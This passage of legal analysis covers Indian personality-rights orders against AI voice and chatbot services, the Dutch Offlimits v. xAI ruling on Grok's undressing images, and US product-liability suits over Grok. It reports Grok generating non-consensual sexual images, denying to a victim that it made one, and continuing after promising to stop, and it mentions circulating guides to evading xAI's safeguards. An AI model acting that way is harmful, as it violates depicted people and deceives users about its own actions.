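Chagla could have reached the same result on narrower grounds. Jammable displayed Singh's name and photograph, and TopMediai's owner used his name to attract customers. This is much like what the Bengaluru pub did, and Chagla needed no new theory about tools to condemn it. But Chagla's sentence is broad enough to cover a general voice converter that uses nobody's identity in its advertising and learns from whatever clip the customer uploads. He cited no earlier decision for going that far, and the passage he quoted from *Kapoor* was about users.

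A later court would do better to limit his rule to tools that offer or promote a particular person's voice, because nearly every voice-cloning tool could copy some celebrity, including tools people use to clone their own voices. The narrower rule would be close to the tailored-service test in *Cox*. It would also fit Bhosle's case, since Mayk's site allegedly offered a clone of her voice.

### The model, the named voice and the link

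None of the orders clearly requires an AI company to delete or retrain a general model. Each order prohibits uses of one person's identity, and the specific items ordered removed are mostly web pages.

| Order | AI services restrained | Removal required of them |
|---|---|---|
| Arijit Singh, Bombay High Court, July 2024 | Jammable, TopMediai's owner and others | Links listed in an exhibit |
| Asha Bhosle, Bombay High Court, September 2025 | Mayk and its site | The page offering her voice, with copies handed over for destruction |
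| Jubin Nautiyal, Delhi High Court, February 2026 | Jammable and others | No specific links |
| Sonakshi Sinha, Delhi High Court, March 2026 | Character.AI and JanitorAI | Five links |
| Khushi Kapoor, Delhi High Court, August 2026 | SeaArt and JanitorAI | None by the companies themselves |

Bhosle's order comes closest to covering the AI model itself. Mayk had to hand over all copies of the "Impugned Materials" for destruction, including any stored on its servers or in "artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer systems". However, the exhibit that defines those materials is a copy of the web page offering her voice. Mayk had to destroy its clone of Bhosle's voice if "Impugned Materials" includes the software that produces it, but deleting the page might have been enough if the term covers only what the exhibit shows.

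Nautiyal's order most naturally applies to a voice offered under his name. A site that lists him in a menu could comply by deleting its model of his voice while keeping the converter and all the other singers' voices.

A customer may be able to undo that quickly. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, writes that tools such as Jammable need only a few seconds of audio to clone a voice. Somebody could upload a clip of Nautiyal and call the result "Dehradun singer". Gedela barred the use of Nautiyal's persona "directly and/or indirectly", which might make the company responsible for that clone too, but he did not say whether the company had to check uploads. Sinha's order has the same problem, because a user can write a new character in minutes and the order gave her no explicit right to send the companies further links.

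The most drastic measure came in *Hrithik Roshan v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (2025), a suit by the actor Hrithik Roshan in the Delhi High Court. Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora told five companies that she treated as domain registrars to suspend the domains of listed websites, including the AI image generator Craiyon, until the owners promised the court that they would respect Roshan's rights. She told Jammable to remove only its page for Roshan's voice. Suspending a developer's domain over a few pictures of one actor cuts off every customer who reaches the developer there. One listed item was a page of Roshan memes on a WordPress blog, so Arora's direction, read literally, would have suspended all of wordpress.com, presumably unintentionally.

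### What the absent companies did not argue

Lawyers for three other defendants attended Nautiyal's hearing, but nobody represented the AI platforms. Only the domain registrar GoDaddy appeared at Sinha's hearing. The judge had excused Sinha from sending the papers to the AI companies and sellers in advance, so we can't infer from their absence whether they had a defence. SeaArt and JanitorAI were absent in August, when Google, Meta and Reddit had lawyers in court.

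Roshan's case shows that a defendant can gain by appearing in court. Meta's lawyer argued that removing entire fan pages would be disproportionate, and Arora left those pages up. She ordered Meta to identify the people behind them so that Roshan could add those people to the suit and the court could hear them before deciding whether to remove the pages. No one made that argument for the fan accounts on Nautiyal's list. One online seller told Arora that it had already removed its listings and would have done so earlier if Roshan had asked.

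The AI company Jammable could have argued that its users created the voices, or asked what checks the ban on voice models required. It could also have objected that nobody had compared a clone with Nautiyal's singing, though a model labelled with his name makes him fairly easy to identify.

A chatbot company would probably have raised a free expression defense. Some characters based on actors are jokes, and an order against every use of Sinha's persona for "personal gain" makes no exception for them. Another Delhi judge, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani, was more careful in August. His order (Delhi High Court, 2026) separated commercial exploitation and sexually vulgar material from satire and parody, which he thought free speech might protect. That distinction might have protected a harmless chatbot, though it would not have protected an obscene one.

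Jurisdiction was the most obvious objection, and in Nautiyal's case the court raised it itself. Bar and Bench reported that the court asked why he had sued in Delhi when he was based in Uttarakhand and some of the defendants were in Romania and the United Arab Emirates. The written order does not include an answer. An Indian court may well be entitled to act on a service that people in India can use, but nobody tested that claim, and a foreign court asked to enforce the order might want to see the reasoning.

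The orders do not record Jammable, Mayk, Character Technologies, JanitorAI or SeaArt appearing or challenging jurisdiction. It is unclear whether they removed anything. Jammable has had several chances to respond. After Singh's suit, it was a defendant in suits by Roshan, Nautiyal and the singer Kumar Sanu, who also won an interim injunction, according to BananaIP's *Creating Similar Voices with AI Infringes Celebrity Rights, Kumar Sanu Case Confirms*.

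An order for Singh protects only Singh, so the repetition doesn't prove that Jammable disobeyed any order. JanitorAI could remove its Sinha characters in March and still carry characters of Khushi Kapoor in August without breaching Sinha's order. This arrangement benefits companies that ignore it and works poorly for everyone else. Each celebrity has to hire lawyers and find the links, and an earlier celebrity's order doesn't protect someone who can't afford to do that.

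### The Bachchans' request about training

The actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan, who are married, asked the Delhi High Court for a remedy that would work earlier in the process. They sued in September 2025 over fake videos and merchandise, and the court quickly granted interim relief. The Delhi judge found that the misuse of Aishwarya's name and images with AI had harmed both her income and her dignity, according to passages that Doctor later quoted in the Bombay High Court's order in Bhosle's case.

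The Bachchans also wanted Google to keep the fake videos on YouTube from being used to train other companies' AI models, Reuters reported that October. YouTube lets uploaders opt in to such training. The couple argued that a model trained on fakes could produce more of them, even after YouTube had taken the originals down.

Their worry is reasonable, since removing a video from YouTube does not affect a copy that a developer has already used. But the request was addressed to Google as the platform, which can control its own permission setting far more easily than what another company copies. The court asked Google to reply in writing before a hearing on 15 January 2026. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request.

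## Offlimits v. xAI: a Dutch court orders a developer to stop sexualised images

The developer xAI argued its side in court in Amsterdam, which the AI companies restrained in India do not appear to have done. Its lawyers told a judge that users were responsible for the images they made with its chatbot, Grok, and that Grok could no longer undress people. On 26 March 2026 the judge ruled against xAI and the social network X, and prohibited xAI from generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls it the first European ruling to bind an AI image generator over sexual content made without consent. The ruling is provisional, and the judge left open whether xAI is liable for the images.

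### Eleven days of image editing

Grok answers questions and makes pictures and short videos, and is available in its own apps, on grok.com and inside X. From around 29 December 2025, X's users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok. A user could click on anyone's photograph to open it in Grok, then click again to post the edited version on X, according to the Amsterdam District Court's judgment, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026). Many users had Grok undress the people in the photographs, including children.

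The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. Its researchers estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images that appeared on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,338 that seemed to show children. That is about three images a second, and one that seemed to show a child every 41 seconds.

The figure of 23,000 is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a sample and from judgements about how old someone looks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is firmer than the estimate allows. The figure of 3 million may also include pictures of invented adults or of people who had consented, but it leaves out everything that users made and never posted. Even if the 3 million estimate were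 ten times too high, Grok would have produced 300,000 sexualised images in eleven days.

xAI and X introduced restrictions in steps:

- On about 4 January, by its own account, xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children.
- On about 9 January, it limited image generation to paying users.
- On 14 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes.
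- By 20 January, according to xAI, stricter safeguards for images of real people applied worldwide.

The Guardian reported on 16 January that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos and post them on X.

### A foundation sues for people it does not name

Offlimits is an Amsterdam foundation that works against online sexual abuse. It received a surge of reports after the launch and thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X to demand that they stop. They did not reply, so on 19 February it applied for *kort geding*, a Dutch summary procedure for quick provisional decisions on urgent matters. The judge held a hearing on 12 March and ruled two weeks later, 50 days after the first letter.

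Under Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code, a foundation can sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its statutes cover those interests and it safeguards them adequately. The judge applied a lighter version of the test, meant for cases with an idealistic aim, partly because Offlimits did not ask for damages. Offlimits did not have to name any victims or prove how many people it represented. xAI and X objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate, as the article requires. The judge pointed out that the companies had not answered Offlimits' letter and that Offlimits had attended the meeting they eventually proposed.

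Each Indian order protects one celebrity, whereas the order Offlimits obtained protects everyone who lives in the Netherlands, including people whose pictures nobody has yet altered. Residents did not have to draw more attention to the images by suing, but they also received no money.

### Three foreign companies and two legal grounds

The defendants were xAI in California, X Corp in Texas and X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, which runs X in Europe. In finding that a Dutch court had jurisdiction over them, the judge considered pictures of real people separately from pictures of invented children.

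A picture of a real person involves that person's personal data. The GDPR lets people sue the company that decides how to process their data in the member state where they live. xAI's European privacy policy names xAI as that company for residents of the Netherlands, and X's policy names the Dublin company. The judge's reasoning is weak on one point, because it treated Offlimits as the person whose data was at stake, although a foundation has no personal data of its own. It would have been more accurate to treat Offlimits as acting for the people whose data was at stake.

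A picture of an invented child may involve nobody's personal data, so Offlimits relied on general tort law. EU rules gave the court jurisdiction over the Dublin company because the alleged harm occurred in the Netherlands. Where the GDPR did not give the court jurisdiction over the American companies, Dutch procedural law did, because the claims against all three companies were closely connected.

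The bans have different legal bases. The judge held that undressing people in images without their consent breaches the GDPR, and that generating child abuse material, or helping others to generate it, breaches Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, which covers conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour.

Offlimits said when it announced the case that it was also invoking portrait rights, criminal law and the Digital Services Act, but the judge ruled without relying on them. Unlike many American publicity claims, the successful claim did not depend on commercial use, so people who are not famous have the same protection as celebrities.

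Data protection law may give claimants a further advantage. Jahangir connects the ruling to *Russmedia*, a December 2025 decision in which the EU's highest court held that platforms can't use the Digital Services Act's safe harbour to escape their GDPR obligations. The Amsterdam judge did not cite that decision.

### The video of 9 March

On 6 March, lawyers for xAI and X wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people or child abuse material. When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise but gave no details, and the lawyers asked for the account, tool, prompts, dates and results. Later that day, Offlimits used a photograph of a real person to make a sexualised video with Grok. It sent the companies examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

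xAI had denied that Grok permitted such images at all, so a single video was enough to cast doubt on its claim. One video would have proved very little if xAI had claimed only that its filters stopped nearly every attempt. The judge was struck that the denial and the video came on the same day. The judgment dates the letter containing the denial three days earlier, though xAI was still making the same claim at the hearing.

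Some of xAI's arguments also weakened its case. The company said that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also that a 100 percent guarantee was technically impossible. It described safeguards for grok.com and for Grok inside X without explaining why they apparently did not cover the separate Grok app.

xAI had also repeated Offlimits' prompts, and Grok inside X had refused them. The judge did not find this reassuring, and rightly so. A generative model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, and a developer that knows the exact wording of a request can block it without fixing the wider problem.

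xAI admitted that it had not tested prompts that specified a minor's age, because such prompts are illegal. This is a real difficulty for any developer, since checking whether a model will produce child abuse material may mean producing some. But a company that has not run the test is in no position to call the result impossible.

Offlimits also submitted images of an invented person it described as a minor. The judge could not establish the person's age and did not decide whether the images were illegal, but thought they showed that users could still test the limits of Grok's safeguards.

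The judge also concluded that the video breached the privacy of the person shown, because Grok had not checked for consent. The judgment does not identify that person. If they had volunteered for the test, the video was good evidence that Grok did not check for consent, but not that it had violated anyone's rights. xAI does not appear to have raised this point.

### The argument that users are responsible

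xAI argued that the user generates the image and that Grok is only the user's instrument. It has kept to this position since. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, while facing American suits that argue the opposite, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*.

The Amsterdam judge did not think the argument prevented an order. A court can order a company to stop something without first deciding who is liable for it. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, the judge considered it the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was liable for them alongside the users.

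European courts already use this reasoning against hosts, and the judge called xAI an "internet intermediary". That label is generous to xAI, because Grok creates the pictures itself instead of storing other people's, as a host does. If a later court took the label literally, xAI might claim a host's protection against damages.

But the judge also found it plausible that the companies were contributing, unlawfully and through their own fault, to a climate of online abuse, which sounds much more like a wrong of their own. A court deciding a claim for damages would have to choose between these two descriptions.

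### What each company must do

| Company | What the judge prohibited | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images with the function that partly or wholly undresses people without their explicit consent | People who live in the Netherlands |
| xAI | Making, distributing, offering, publicly displaying or possessing sexual images with the function that generates child pornography as Dutch law defines it | Acts in the Netherlands |
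| X Corp | Offering Grok as part of X for as long as Grok breaches the undressing ban | People who live in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok as part of X for as long as Grok breaches either ban | The same limits as the two bans on xAI |

Each company must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. A company that breaches its orders owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The judge set this cap for each company, as PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reported, although Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026) mentions a single cap. The three companies could therefore owe up to €30 million in total, after 100 days of breaches by each.

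That is a modest sum for these defendants. MLex reported in August that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, including costs from disputes over Grok's sexualised images.

The orders against the X companies may worry them more than the money does. Read literally, they require X to remove the whole chatbot, including its ability to answer ordinary questions, for as long as the image function fails. The judge justified this by pointing to how closely the two services work together. X had also offered no evidence that it did more to prevent the spread of the images than xAI did to prevent their creation.

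### Does the ban apply worldwide?

Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere. Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir the same. Brandstätter (2026) reports this more cautiously in *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*, as an argument about what X will have to do in practice.

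The argument is convincing in practice. Online companies often comply with a national order by blocking users whose internet addresses are in that country. That would not be enough here, because the undressing ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, and the user can be anywhere. If a man in Texas uses Grok to undress a woman who lives in Utrecht, xAI has breached the order. Her photograph doesn't show where she lives, and a face database of all Dutch residents would itself intrude on their privacy. xAI's realistic options are to require reliable proof of consent from everyone shown or to disable the function for all users.

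Legally, though, Offlimits won less than it claims. It had asked for a ban on undressing images "in any case" of people who live in the Netherlands, wording that could have covered people elsewhere too. The judge left out "in any case", which limited the ban to people who live there, and rejected Offlimits's other requests. xAI does not breach the order, or owe Offlimits anything, if Grok makes an undressing image of a woman who lives in Toronto.

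The judge accepted that the order can cover conduct abroad. X Corp doesn't offer its services in the Netherlands, but if it helps to spread an undressed picture of a Dutch resident elsewhere, that person suffers the harm in the Netherlands. An invented child has no place of residence, so the judge declined to rule on the distribution of such images outside the Netherlands. X Corp is therefore bound only by the ban on undressed pictures, and not by the ban on child abuse material. xAI could in theory comply with the second ban by blocking users in the Netherlands, though it says it wants to prevent this material everywhere.

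xAI is in an awkward position to object to a worldwide effect, because it told Offlimits that its January safeguards already applied globally. If those safeguards worked, the order would require no further change to Grok.

### A duty of result and a duty of effort

Dutch lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make a reasonable effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel breaks that promise if it doesn't arrive, while a doctor who treats a patient carefully has usually met her duty even if the patient stays ill.

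The orders against xAI look like duties of result, though the judge used neither term. They prohibit the company from generating certain images and do not mention filters, testing or reasonable care. The judge wrote that xAI and the Dublin company would owe no penalties if, as they said, they really had made it impossible to generate and spread the images.

The difference matters for a generative model. Suppose users try 10,000 times a day to undress people who live in the Netherlands, and xAI's filters stop 99.9 percent of the attempts, so ten images get through each day. Under a duty of effort, a court would ask whether a careful developer could have done better, looking at how xAI tested its filters, how fast it responded to complaints and how many people it assigned to the work. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most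 of 2025, which would be damaging evidence in such a case.

Under a duty of result, the ten images are a breach regardless of the size of the team. xAI would owe €100,000 for that day, the same as if 5,000 images had got through. Better filters would therefore not reduce the daily penalty unless they were perfect, which xAI has said is technically impossible. The safest way to comply is to remove the function, or at least to refuse every edit that makes a real person's clothing more revealing. That would also block some harmless edits, such as those a swimwear designer makes to photos of a model who has agreed to them.

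This is a strict standard, but xAI's own position contributed a lot to it. Both sides agreed that Grok should not make these images, and xAI said it had already stopped them, so the judge could order exactly that without asking for more than xAI claimed to have done. A developer that disclosed how often its filters failed, and explained why they could not do better, would have a stronger argument for a duty of effort. xAI also decides whether Grok offers the function at all, so it can prevent Grok from making the images, whereas a host can't stop people from owning illegal pictures.

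The duty may also be less strict than it appears. Dutch procedure allows the court that imposed a penalty to reduce or lift it if compliance is impossible. xAI could ask for this after a few isolated failures, but it would have to explain why it could not switch the function off.

A court could instead specify how a developer must prevent the images. The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. A developer would know more clearly what to do under such an order, but could obey it and still produce the images.

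### Since the judgment

There is no report of an appeal, a penalty payment or a letter from xAI explaining how it had complied. An appeal alone would not have suspended the orders, because the judge made them enforceable immediately.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were also circulating publicly. These findings are good evidence that the safeguards were incomplete, but they do not establish a breach of the Dutch order unless some of the people shown live in the Netherlands.

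Offlimits may find a breach hard to prove. If it tests Grok with a photograph of a volunteer, xAI can answer that the volunteer consented. If it uses a photograph of someone who has not consented, it creates the kind of image it is trying to stop. It will probably have to rely on reports from people whose photographs other users have digitally undressed, and those people may not know which tool was used.

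Regulators could impose broader duties, but they are taking longer. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a GDPR investigation in February. SpaceX has warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026). On 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle described the Commission's case as still open. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk. The Commission could act on that omission without deciding whether xAI or its users made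 the images.

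## American suits over Grok: defective product or protected platform

The Amsterdam judge could order xAI to stop without deciding who made the images. Americans who sued over similar images want damages, so a court will have to decide whether xAI is liable for what Grok produced. In three suits filed between January and March 2026, the plaintiffs call Grok a defective product. xAI says that users create the images. No reported ruling addresses either position, because the judges have so far dealt mostly with which courts should hear the cases and whether plaintiffs may stay anonymous.

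### Who is suing, and where

On 2 January a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next morning she found that Grok, at another user's request, had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued as Jane Doe on 23 January in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In her *Class Action Complaint*, she says X refused to remove the picture and took it down only on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images.

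Doe sued two xAI companies, not X, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had shown in such images without consent. Her eleven claims include design defect, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and violation of section 3344, California's publicity statute. Three more plaintiffs have joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Two are X users from Ohio and New Jersey. The third, "South Carolina Roe", is not alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and she learned of it after his arrest.

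xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. He refused both requests on 28 September, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. That is the latest known ruling in the case.

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued in a New York state court on 15 January. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, some showing her as a child, and continued after responding that it would stop. Her central claim is that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan and filed its own suit against her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York.

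Within days the Manhattan judge denied her request for an emergency order and asked why the case should not go to Texas, the legal newsletter Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). In July he refused to pause a transfer to Texas while she asked the federal appeals court in New York to block it. He thought she was unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). She has called xAI's Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let that suit continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). There is no report of how the appeals court or the Texas court ruled.

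The three Tennessee teenagers filed their suit on 16 March, also in the Northern District of California and as Jane Does. They say that people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says that xAI profited partly by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. Where that happened, there were two developers, because xAI trained the model and another company sold the tool.

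In July the teenagers' lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability trained its models on abuse material and released them for anyone to download, and that other companies used them to build "nudify" apps. The claims include product liability and negligence, according to the newsletter Law4Startups. No ruling on the new complaint has been reported.

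### When a model counts as defective

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes even if it was careful. Courts developed the rule for things like cars and power tools, so xAI may object that a chatbot is a service. A federal judge in Florida rejected that objection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) and allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app. xAI has also called its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "product" in court, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state filed that brief to defend its ban on nudification tools against xAI's challenge.

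California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can win on either. Its supreme court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader operator hit by falling lumber.

The consumer expectation test asks whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A juror doesn't need an engineer to know that a car's brakes shouldn't fail at a traffic light. The test is awkward to apply to Grok because xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode, and a consumer who asked for a picture of someone undressed got what he expected.

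California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), which involved a driver hit by another person's defective car. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they never had a chance to inspect the product. Doe is a bystander in this sense, and most people who post a holiday photograph probably don't expect the site's chatbot to generate an image of them undressed. But courts reserve the consumer expectation test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and an image model may be too unfamiliar for the test to apply.

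The risk-benefit test probably suits Doe better. If she shows that Grok's design caused her injury, xAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost and what users would have lost under it.

Everything depends on what goes on the scales. Grok as a whole writes code and answers homework questions, and few jurors would want it withdrawn. Doe's target is the decision to let Grok sexualise a stranger's photograph and post the result. A Grok that refused would lose some harmless uses, such as edits that adults request of their own pictures, but not much else. (Her complaint accidentally gets the test backwards. It alleges that Grok's risks are "significantly outweighed by any benefit".)

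St. Clair's position is harder. As Baldocchi explains, New York requires the plaintiff to prove that the design was unreasonably unsafe. She must also show that a safer design was feasible, and Texas requires the same by statute. If X's terms bind her, the move to Texas could affect which state's law applies.

xAI forbids users to undress real people, but a rule in the terms does not make a design safe. A manufacturer also answers for misuse that it should have foreseen. The Minnesota brief quotes a warning to investors from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, that third parties had already used its AI "for improper purposes". Even so, the kind of injury may be a problem. Product liability grew up around broken bones and burned houses, and Doe alleges distress, lost time and damage to her reputation. xAI can argue that such losses belong under privacy law or defamation.

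Doe's likeness claims avoid that difficulty but have others. Under section 3344, she must show that xAI *knowingly* used her likeness on a product or to sell one. She argues that free image editing on X worked as a trial offer from 24 December until 8 January, when xAI began telling people who asked for such pictures to subscribe. This is decent evidence that xAI made money from the feature, but weaker evidence that anyone at xAI knew about Doe or that her face in particular sold subscriptions.

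### Other companies' safeguards as evidence

To show that a safer Grok was possible, Doe points to what she says competitors already do. Her complaint describes five measures as standard in the industry:

- **Filtering the training data.** OpenAI and Google remove sexual and abusive pictures before training, which makes a model less likely to produce them. Doe alleges that xAI did not.
- **Red teaming.** Companies pay outside experts to try to defeat the safeguards before release. Doe says xAI did not do this adequately.
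- **Prompt filtering.** Software blocks a request that is likely to lead to a sexualised picture of a real person. According to Doe, xAI did not implement this properly for Grok on X.
- **System prompts.** These are standing instructions that the model receives with every request. xAI's published instructions told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions said otherwise. A separate safety prompt covered child abuse material but not fake pictures of adults.
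- **Image classifiers.** A second program inspects the finished picture before anyone sees it. Doe alleges that xAI used none, or none that worked.

The list helps plaintiffs rebut the usual defence that a safer design would be too expensive or would ruin the product. If two large competitors sell popular image generators with these measures, xAI could presumably have done so too. But common practice does not prove safety, and a jury would need to know how often the competitors' systems fail.

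Doe also overstates her case by saying that any one of four measures would have prevented the images if xAI had used it properly. Red teaming only finds weaknesses, which someone must then fix, and she herself describes data filtering as reducing a tendency. Legally, she needs to show only that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury.

The best evidence of a feasible alternative may come from xAI. In mid-January it announced that Grok would stop making such edits of real people in some places. Doe says this limited the images in Britain but did nothing in the United States. A company that can turn off a function in one country can usually do so in others. Federal evidence rules stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but they allow the repair as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes feasibility. According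 to the state's brief in the Minnesota case, an xAI witness described the technology as an image-editing feature that the company can deactivate selectively.

xAI told the Amsterdam court that no filter is perfect. That would be a poor answer here, because the alternative design has to be safer, not perfect. Under American "strict" liability, a developer with good filters could therefore escape paying for an image that would put it in breach of the Dutch order.

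Doe proposes two further changes that need no image recognition. xAI could have stopped Grok from posting edited pictures publicly and let it delete its own posts when the person shown asked. Either change would have helped Doe during the three days she spent reporting the picture, but they would not have helped Roe, whose images never appeared on X.

Which designs are feasible also depends on how a company releases its model. xAI runs Grok on its own servers and can inspect each request. Once somebody downloads a Stability model, Stability can't inspect their requests, and they can remove any filter supplied with it. So the case against Stability would have to rest mainly on the training data and the decision to release the model.

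### Who provided the picture?

Section 230 could end many of these claims before a jury hears about safeguards. The parties will argue over whether the plaintiffs are treating xAI as the publisher or speaker of the images, and whether someone else provided those images.

xAI can repeat its Amsterdam argument that Grok is only the instrument of the user, who chose the photograph and typed the request. In its Minnesota complaint, xAI already describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The plaintiffs say that the user provided a lawful photograph and a sentence, and that Grok made the picture.

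The statute covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information, which seems to favor the plaintiffs, but courts have read those words narrowly. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site in that case was not protected for requiring users to state their sex and whether they had children, but it was protected for whatever they wrote in a blank comments box.

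Suppose a customer uses an AI writing tool to review a bakery. If he complains of a stale roll and the tool corrects his spelling, it has changed the text without contributing anything unlawful. If the tool makes up a claim that the bakery failed a health inspection, the unlawful part is the tool's. But suppose the customer asks for that false claim, and the tool writes three convincing paragraphs about mice in the flour. The tool has then added the details that make people believe the customer's lie.

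Most requests to Grok resemble the mice example, in that the user had the idea and Grok made it convincing. But the plaintiffs have a better argument than the bakery would. The customer's accusation is already defamatory when he types it, whereas a request to put Doe in a bikini is only an unpleasant sentence. The harm to her comes from a realistic picture of a body that people take for hers. That picture did not exist until Grok generated it, so generating it looks like a material contribution.

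Some of Grok's output resembles the invented health inspection. Doe's complaint describes a reporter who asked for videos of Taylor Swift in August 2025 and received topless ones without requesting nudity. If that is accurate, xAI can hardly argue that the user supplied the unlawful part. A court might therefore rule differently on different prompts, which would make a class action harder to run.

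Grok published Doe's picture from the @grok account, which xAI operates, rather than from the account of the user who asked for it. xAI will therefore have difficulty describing her claims over the posting as claims about somebody else's speech.

Doe can also argue that her design claims don't treat xAI as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher. But calling a claim "design defect" is not enough. In 2024 the same court rejected product claims against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, because they were really about users' abusive messages.

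The Ninth Circuit reads the intellectual property exception narrowly, so Doe cannot rely on it for her section 3344 claim. St. Clair's case may go to a Texas judge, who would not have to follow these Ninth Circuit decisions.

In reported rulings on likeness claims, no court has yet decided whether Section 230 protects a developer from liability for an image its own model generated. The closest case is *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness, alleging that Meta's advertising tools had helped assemble them. Judge Pitts, who now has Doe's case, refused to dismiss the suit because the parties disputed whether the tools were neutral, which was a question of fact.

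Companies can still defend ordinary hosting by arguing that they merely host content. On the day Pitts kept Doe's case in California, another federal judge there used Section 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps that other people had written and Google had carried in its app store, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). A lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal says the hosting defence "is falling apart", but it is too early to say that even of image generators.

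Both sides risk contradicting themselves. The more firmly xAI says that users create the images, the harder it is for xAI to claim Grok's output as its own protected speech. Minnesota has the opposite problem, because it argues that Grok is not speech by citing a case that the defendant won under Section 230. It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit wrote that the defendant's tools for other people's communication were "not content in and of themselves".

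### What the terms of service can do

xAI's terms require users to bring disputes about "the Service" in the federal court for northern Texas or in the state courts of two Texas counties, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. X's terms also send its users to northern Texas. That district does not include Bastrop, where X has its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice was "a form of judge shopping".

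A clause like this decides only where a case is heard, but it can still be expensive for a plaintiff. It also raises the separate questions of whether she agreed to the terms and whether they cover her complaint.

xAI says that the three X users in Doe's case agreed to X's terms because each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about updated terms and kept using their accounts through June, months after Doe sued xAI. Doe's lawyers reply that xAI produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey plaintiff opened his account in 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later versions.

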